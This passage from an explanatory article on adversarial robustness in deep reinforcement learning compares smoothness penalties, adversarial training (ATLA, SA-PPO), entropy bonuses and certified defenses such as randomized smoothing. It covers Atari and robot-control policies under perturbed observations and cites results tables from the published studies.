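Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), which Siddharth Mysore and colleagues published in 2021, addresses a more everyday problem. Learned controllers often send rapidly changing commands that waste power and wear out motors. CAPS adds two penalties:

λ₁ × |π(s) - π(next s)| + λ₂ × |π(s) - π(s̄)|,

where π(s) is the action in state s and s̄ is a random state near s. The nearby state is a random draw, not the worst case, so CAPS needs no search and offers no guarantee.

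The one-number controller shows why the successive-state penalty isn't enough on its own. If the action is k times the observation, that penalty is proportional to k times the distance x moves in one step, so it falls to zero once x settles, however large k is. A policy with a high gain can therefore look smooth in a simulator with perfect sensors and then jitter on hardware, where noise changes the observation at every step. The nearby-state penalty discourages high gain because it grows with k even when x is still.

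On a real quadrotor drone, CAPS reduced power consumption by almost 80%, and training consistently produced controllers that could fly. This is good evidence that smoother actions help on hardware, but power consumption doesn't measure how well the drone would fly with wrong sensor readings. Penalties on actions also don't account for where those actions lead, which Young and Pugeault's penalty on predicted futures addresses more directly.

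### When a policy reacts too little

A small change in action can do more harm than a large one if it leaves an error uncorrected. For example, lowering the gain in the one-number controller from 1.2 to 0.25 makes the push change only about a fifth as much for a given sensor error, but a constant error then moves x about four times as far from zero. A penalty on the change in action therefore favors the lower gain, even though the lower gain has a worse worst case. This is consistent with the bound, which only sets an upper limit on the loss. The loss is also measured against the policy's own return without an attack, so a policy that never reacts to its observations has zero loss even if its return is low.

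Neural networks show similar effects. When Zhang and colleagues (2021) raised the penalty's weight for SA-PPO on Hopper, the ordinary return fell from 3,705 at their usual weight to 1,436 at the largest. On HalfCheetah, even the usual weight roughly halved the ordinary return, from 7,117 to 3,632. In 2026 tests, defended controllers for a simulated car also drove more slowly.

Supporters of the penalty can reply that this is a matter of tuning, and that ordinary returns sometimes rise, as they did on Humanoid. They can also argue that robustness and ordinary returns conflict only near states where the best action changes. If the pole leans 8 degrees, for example, a one-degree sensor error doesn't change which way to push, so a policy can ignore the error without lowering its return. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) proves that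 the best ordinary policy can also be the most robust one when false observations never change the best action. However, *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) finds that in practice, training against the strongest adversary tends to settle on more robust policies with lower ordinary returns.

### Training against an adversary that keeps learning

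A penalty can make a policy's network react less abruptly to small changes, but the behavior it has learned may still be risky. A robot that walks 10 cm from a ledge is in danger if its position sensor can be off by 20 cm, however smoothly it moves, so it needs to learn to keep farther away.

Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), from the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues, gives the policy practice against such errors:

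1. Hold the adversary fixed, run the policy on the adversary's false observations, and update the policy with PPO.
2. Hold the policy fixed and update the adversary, as in the learned attack.
3. Repeat both steps until training ends.

The policy has to learn from the false observations it acted on. When the researchers used the true states in its updates instead, it did worse.

Memory can help because a false observation says less about the true state than a series of them does. Suppose that the sensor in the one-number controller has an unknown constant error e. The controller observes y = x + e and pushes back by u, so

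next y = 1.2y - u - 0.2e, and therefore e = 5 × (1.2y - u - next y).

The controller can calculate the error exactly from two readings and the push between them, then subtract it. A policy that uses only the latest reading cannot do this. More generally, once the adversary is fixed, the policy faces a task with hidden information, where the best action can depend on the past. Memory is less useful against an adversary that changes its errors to mislead the policy.

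The table compares the methods on four robots, with the same attack budgets as the earlier experiments. It shows returns without an attack and under the strongest attack, and the attacks now include learned adversaries. The policies with memory use an LSTM, a network that carries information from one step to the next.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 → 636 | 4,472 → 1,086 | 5,687 → -872 | 7,117 → -660 |
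| SA-PPO | 3,705 → 1,076 | 4,487 → 2,908 | 4,292 → 2,511 | 3,632 → 3,028 |
| ATLA | 2,559 → 976 | 3,138 → 2,213 | 4,894 → 33 | 5,417 → 2,170 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 → 784 | 2,785 → 1,259 | 5,696 → -513 | 5,609 → -886 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 → 1,224 | 3,920 → 3,219 | 5,612 → 716 | 5,766 → 2,485 |
| ATLA with memory and penalty | 3,291 → 1,772 | 3,842 → 3,239 | 5,359 → 3,765 | 6,157 → 4,806 |

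Memory alone had little effect, but it improved ATLA on every robot. Combining memory, the penalty and the adversary gave the best results under attack on every robot, and on HalfCheetah it avoided much of SA-PPO's loss in ordinary return. Zhang and colleagues write that ATLA without memory beat SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d, but in their reported results it did worse on all four robots. They didn't test memory and the penalty without the adversary, so it isn't clear how much the adversary adds to the full combination.

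Training with ATLA takes a lot of computation. It took 5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for PPO, though both took 10 million on Ant. Each round also needs separate runs to train the adversary, whose learning rates need tuning too. The extra training probably doesn't explain ATLA's gains in robustness, because training ordinary PPO for longer didn't make it any more robust against strong attacks.

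Robustness also does not rise steadily during training. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, the Hopper policy that used all three methods had a return of 3,181 after 80% of training and 2,244 at the end. An engineer should therefore attack several saved versions of a policy before choosing one.

### Rewarding random actions

An entropy bonus rewards a policy for keeping its actions random during training. SAC includes one to encourage exploration, and PPO can add one. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin, 2025) tested whether the bonus also makes policies less sensitive to noise.

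They trained PPO to control two chaotic systems. The Lorenz system has three variables, while the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation describes a pattern that varies across space, such as an unsteady flame front. They used five settings for the bonus, including none, and trained 10 policies at each. The bonus faded to zero over the first quarter of training, so any lasting effect had to survive three-quarters of training without it. The policies learned from accurate observations and then faced random noise at three levels. The researchers measured

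(cost with noise - cost without noise) / cost without noise.

On the Lorenz system, the damage from noise kept falling as the bonus grew. On the Kuramoto-Sivashinsky equation, it fell until the bonus reached an intermediate size, then rose again, most clearly at the highest setting. More randomness in training therefore doesn't always help, and a bonus that suits one system can be too large for another.

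To look for a reason, Hosseinkhan Boucher and colleagues multiplied the norms of the network's layers, which gives a limit on how quickly its output can change with its input. As the bonus grew, this product followed the same pattern, falling throughout on the Lorenz system but falling and then rising on the other. That fits the idea that a moderate bonus leads to smoother policies, although two systems are too few to establish it.

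The experiments used random noise, which can be far less harmful than an attack of the same size. An entropy bonus also doesn't guarantee that runs starting close together will stay close. Walkers trained with SAC, which uses such a bonus, were chaotic in Young and Pugeault's tests.

### Proving that an action won't change

Every result so far depends on how hard the tester searched for harmful observations. Convex relaxation avoids this dependence by bounding how much any observation within the budget can change the network's outputs. If the bounds show that a DQN policy's preferred action always keeps the highest Q-value, the policy has a certificate that no attack within the budget can change its choice at that step.

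Zhang and colleagues calculated the share of steps with a certificate at a budget of 1/255. For policies trained with convex relaxation, the share was 100% in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. For policies trained with a gradient search, it was zero in all four games, but the Pong policy still won every point under attack. A missing certificate can therefore mean that the proof method is too loose for that network.

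When every step of a run has a certificate, the attack can't change any of the actions, so it can't change the return either. Even a few steps without certificates make the return much harder to guarantee. Suppose a BankHeist run lasts 1,000 steps and 16 of them have no certificate. If an attack could choose between two actions at each of those steps, the tester would have to follow 2¹⁶, or 65,536, runs to find the worst return. At RoadRunner's certification rate, about 525 steps would have no certificate, and there would be 2⁵²⁵ runs to follow. The Pong certificates also cover only the starts in the test, because a new start can lead to frames that nobody has checked.

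Return is harder still to bound for robots with continuous actions. The relaxation can bound how much a joint command changes, but turning that into a bound on return requires knowing everything the robot might do next.

Randomized smoothing offers another way to certify an action. The program adds random noise to many copies of an observation, averages the value estimates for each action, and takes the action with the highest average. A small change to the observation can't shift such an average very far. *CROP* (2021), by Fan Wu and colleagues, applies this to DQN policies. If q₁ and q₂ are the two highest averages, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest possible values, the action can't change as long as

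size of the change < (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(q₁) - Φ⁻¹(q₂)],

where σ is the spread of the noise. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. With averages of 0.9 and 0.6, the limit is 0.51σ.

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. Changing each of the 28,224 numbers in an Atari observation by one brightness level gives a size of 0.66. With σ = 0.1, the limit is 0.051, about a thirteenth of that. Raising the limit to 0.66 would take noise with σ = 1.3, which is more than the difference between black and white, and few policies could play with that much noise.

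### Proving a limit on return

Certificates for single actions can also fail in states where errors matter least. When a cart-pole is almost perfectly upright, a tiny sensor error can reverse the push, so no useful certificate is possible, but one wrong push there is easy to correct. A guarantee on return avoids this problem because it allows actions to change as long as the total reward stays high.

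Aounon Kumar, Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proved such a guarantee in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The policy adds fresh random noise with spread σ to each observation before acting on it. Suppose that without an attack its return reaches some target with probability p. If the total size of the attack over the whole run is at most B, the probability of reaching the target is still at least

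Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) - B/σ).

The formula comes from the problem of telling apart two bell curves of spread σ whose centers are B apart. If B is small compared with σ, the noisy observations look almost the same with and without the attack, so the attack can't make any outcome much more or less likely. Kumar and colleagues' main contribution was to prove that this still holds when the attacker watches the run and adapts.

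If 300 independent runs all reach the target, the probability p of reaching it is at least about 99%, with 95% confidence. The guarantee weakens as the attack gets larger.

| Total attack size B | Same-sized attack at each of 500 steps | Guaranteed chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.022σ | 96.6% |
| σ | 0.045σ | 90.8% |
| 2σ | 0.089σ | 62.8% |
| 3σ | 0.134σ | 25.0% |

The middle column shows why guarantees for long runs are modest. To keep B at σ, an error that persists for 500 steps can be only about a twentieth of the size of the added noise. Increasing σ raises this limit, but the guarantee applies to the policy with the noise added, and too much noise makes that policy's ordinary return poor. In the one-number controller, the noise would permanently increase the spread of x.

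Kumar and colleagues obtained useful guarantees on cart-pole, Pong, Freeway and Mountain Car, which are much simpler tasks than controlling a humanoid. *CROP* also gives lower bounds on return, either by smoothing over a whole run or by following every action that an attack could trigger. The second approach can give a tighter bound, but the number of possible runs grows very quickly, as it does with the Atari certificates.

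### What robust training can make worse

A certificate covers only the changes within its budget. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, altered Atari images in ways that require no knowledge of the policy, such as small rotations, shifts and blurring. The table compares four of these with the Carlini-Wagner attack, which computes its changes from the policy. A loss of 100% means the lowest possible score.

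| Change to the image | BankHeist | JamesBond | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner attack | 98.2% | 45.1% | 99.5% |
| Rotation by 1.4 to 3 degrees | 99.7% | 63.5% | 99.0% |
| Shift by one or two pixels | 98.5% | 86.5% | 100% |
| Blurring | 97.9% | 63.5% | 100% |
| Brightness and contrast | 96.6% | 91.3% | 100% |

Simple changes to the picture did about as much damage as the attack, and much more in JamesBond. Korkmaz then tested policies trained with the DQN version of Zhang and colleagues' penalty, and reports that several of these changes harmed those policies more than ordinarily trained ones.

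The guarantees never covered such changes. Shifting an image by one pixel can turn a black pixel white at the edge of an object, a change of 255 brightness levels when the guarantee allowed only one. The proofs can therefore still be correct, but that doesn't explain why the training made policies worse. A policy that learns to ignore faint differences may come to rely more on the exact positions of large shapes, which rotations and shifts alter. An engineer who trains a policy against small pixel changes should also test it with a moved camera and new lighting.

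Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, looked at where the remaining sensitivity lies. For each frame, she calculated the direction g in which a small change most quickly reduces the policy's confidence in its preferred action. She then found the single pattern z, of fixed size, that overlaps most with these directions over 10 episodes by maximizing the average of (z · g)².

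The pattern depends partly on which frames appear in a run. On a scale from 0 to 1, patterns from two ordinary runs of the same policy matched at 0.99 in Freeway but only 0.49 in Pong. Korkmaz compared training methods and found that policies with certified robust training were sensitive to a separate set of directions, and that the strength of this sensitivity varied far more over time than in ordinary policies.

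That is hard to reconcile with her earlier finding that a fixed pattern from an ordinary Pong policy also defeated a defended one. But the earlier study counted lost points, while this one compared the steepest directions, and a pattern can do a lot of harm without following the steepest direction. Both results are reasons to compute attacks on the defended policy itself as well as borrow them from an ordinary one, and to cover the whole run instead of a few frames.

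The defenders can again reply in part that the comparison over time uses standardized gradients, so it shows that the sensitivity is less steady but not that it is greater overall. Also, if every frame has a certificate, no perturbation within the budget can change the policy's actions, whatever its direction.

### Which defenses survive stronger attacks

The policy with the best Ant result in the ATLA table later fell to a return of 220 against Sun and colleagues' adversary, so a policy trained against one learned adversary can still be vulnerable to a stronger one.

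The penalty has worked better, but it gives only partial protection. In the 2025 tests on Walker2d, SA-PPO lost most of its return under the strongest attack but still earned about three times as much as ordinary PPO. So did WocaR-PPO, which avoids training a separate adversary by learning to estimate the policy's worst-case return and using that estimate to improve the policy. RADIAL-PPO, which trains the network using bounds on its output under attack, did barely better than ordinary PPO.

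Defenses also remain vulnerable to attackers with little access, as the 2026 tests on simulated cars showed.

Only the certified results are guaranteed to hold against a better search for attacks. Zhang and colleagues attacked their certified Atari policies with 50 gradient steps instead of 10, and the scores stayed about the same. In Pong, where every step had a certificate, no attack that changed each pixel by at most one brightness level could have lowered the score from the tested starts. No comparable proof exists for the walking robots, so their returns under attack are only the lowest found so far.
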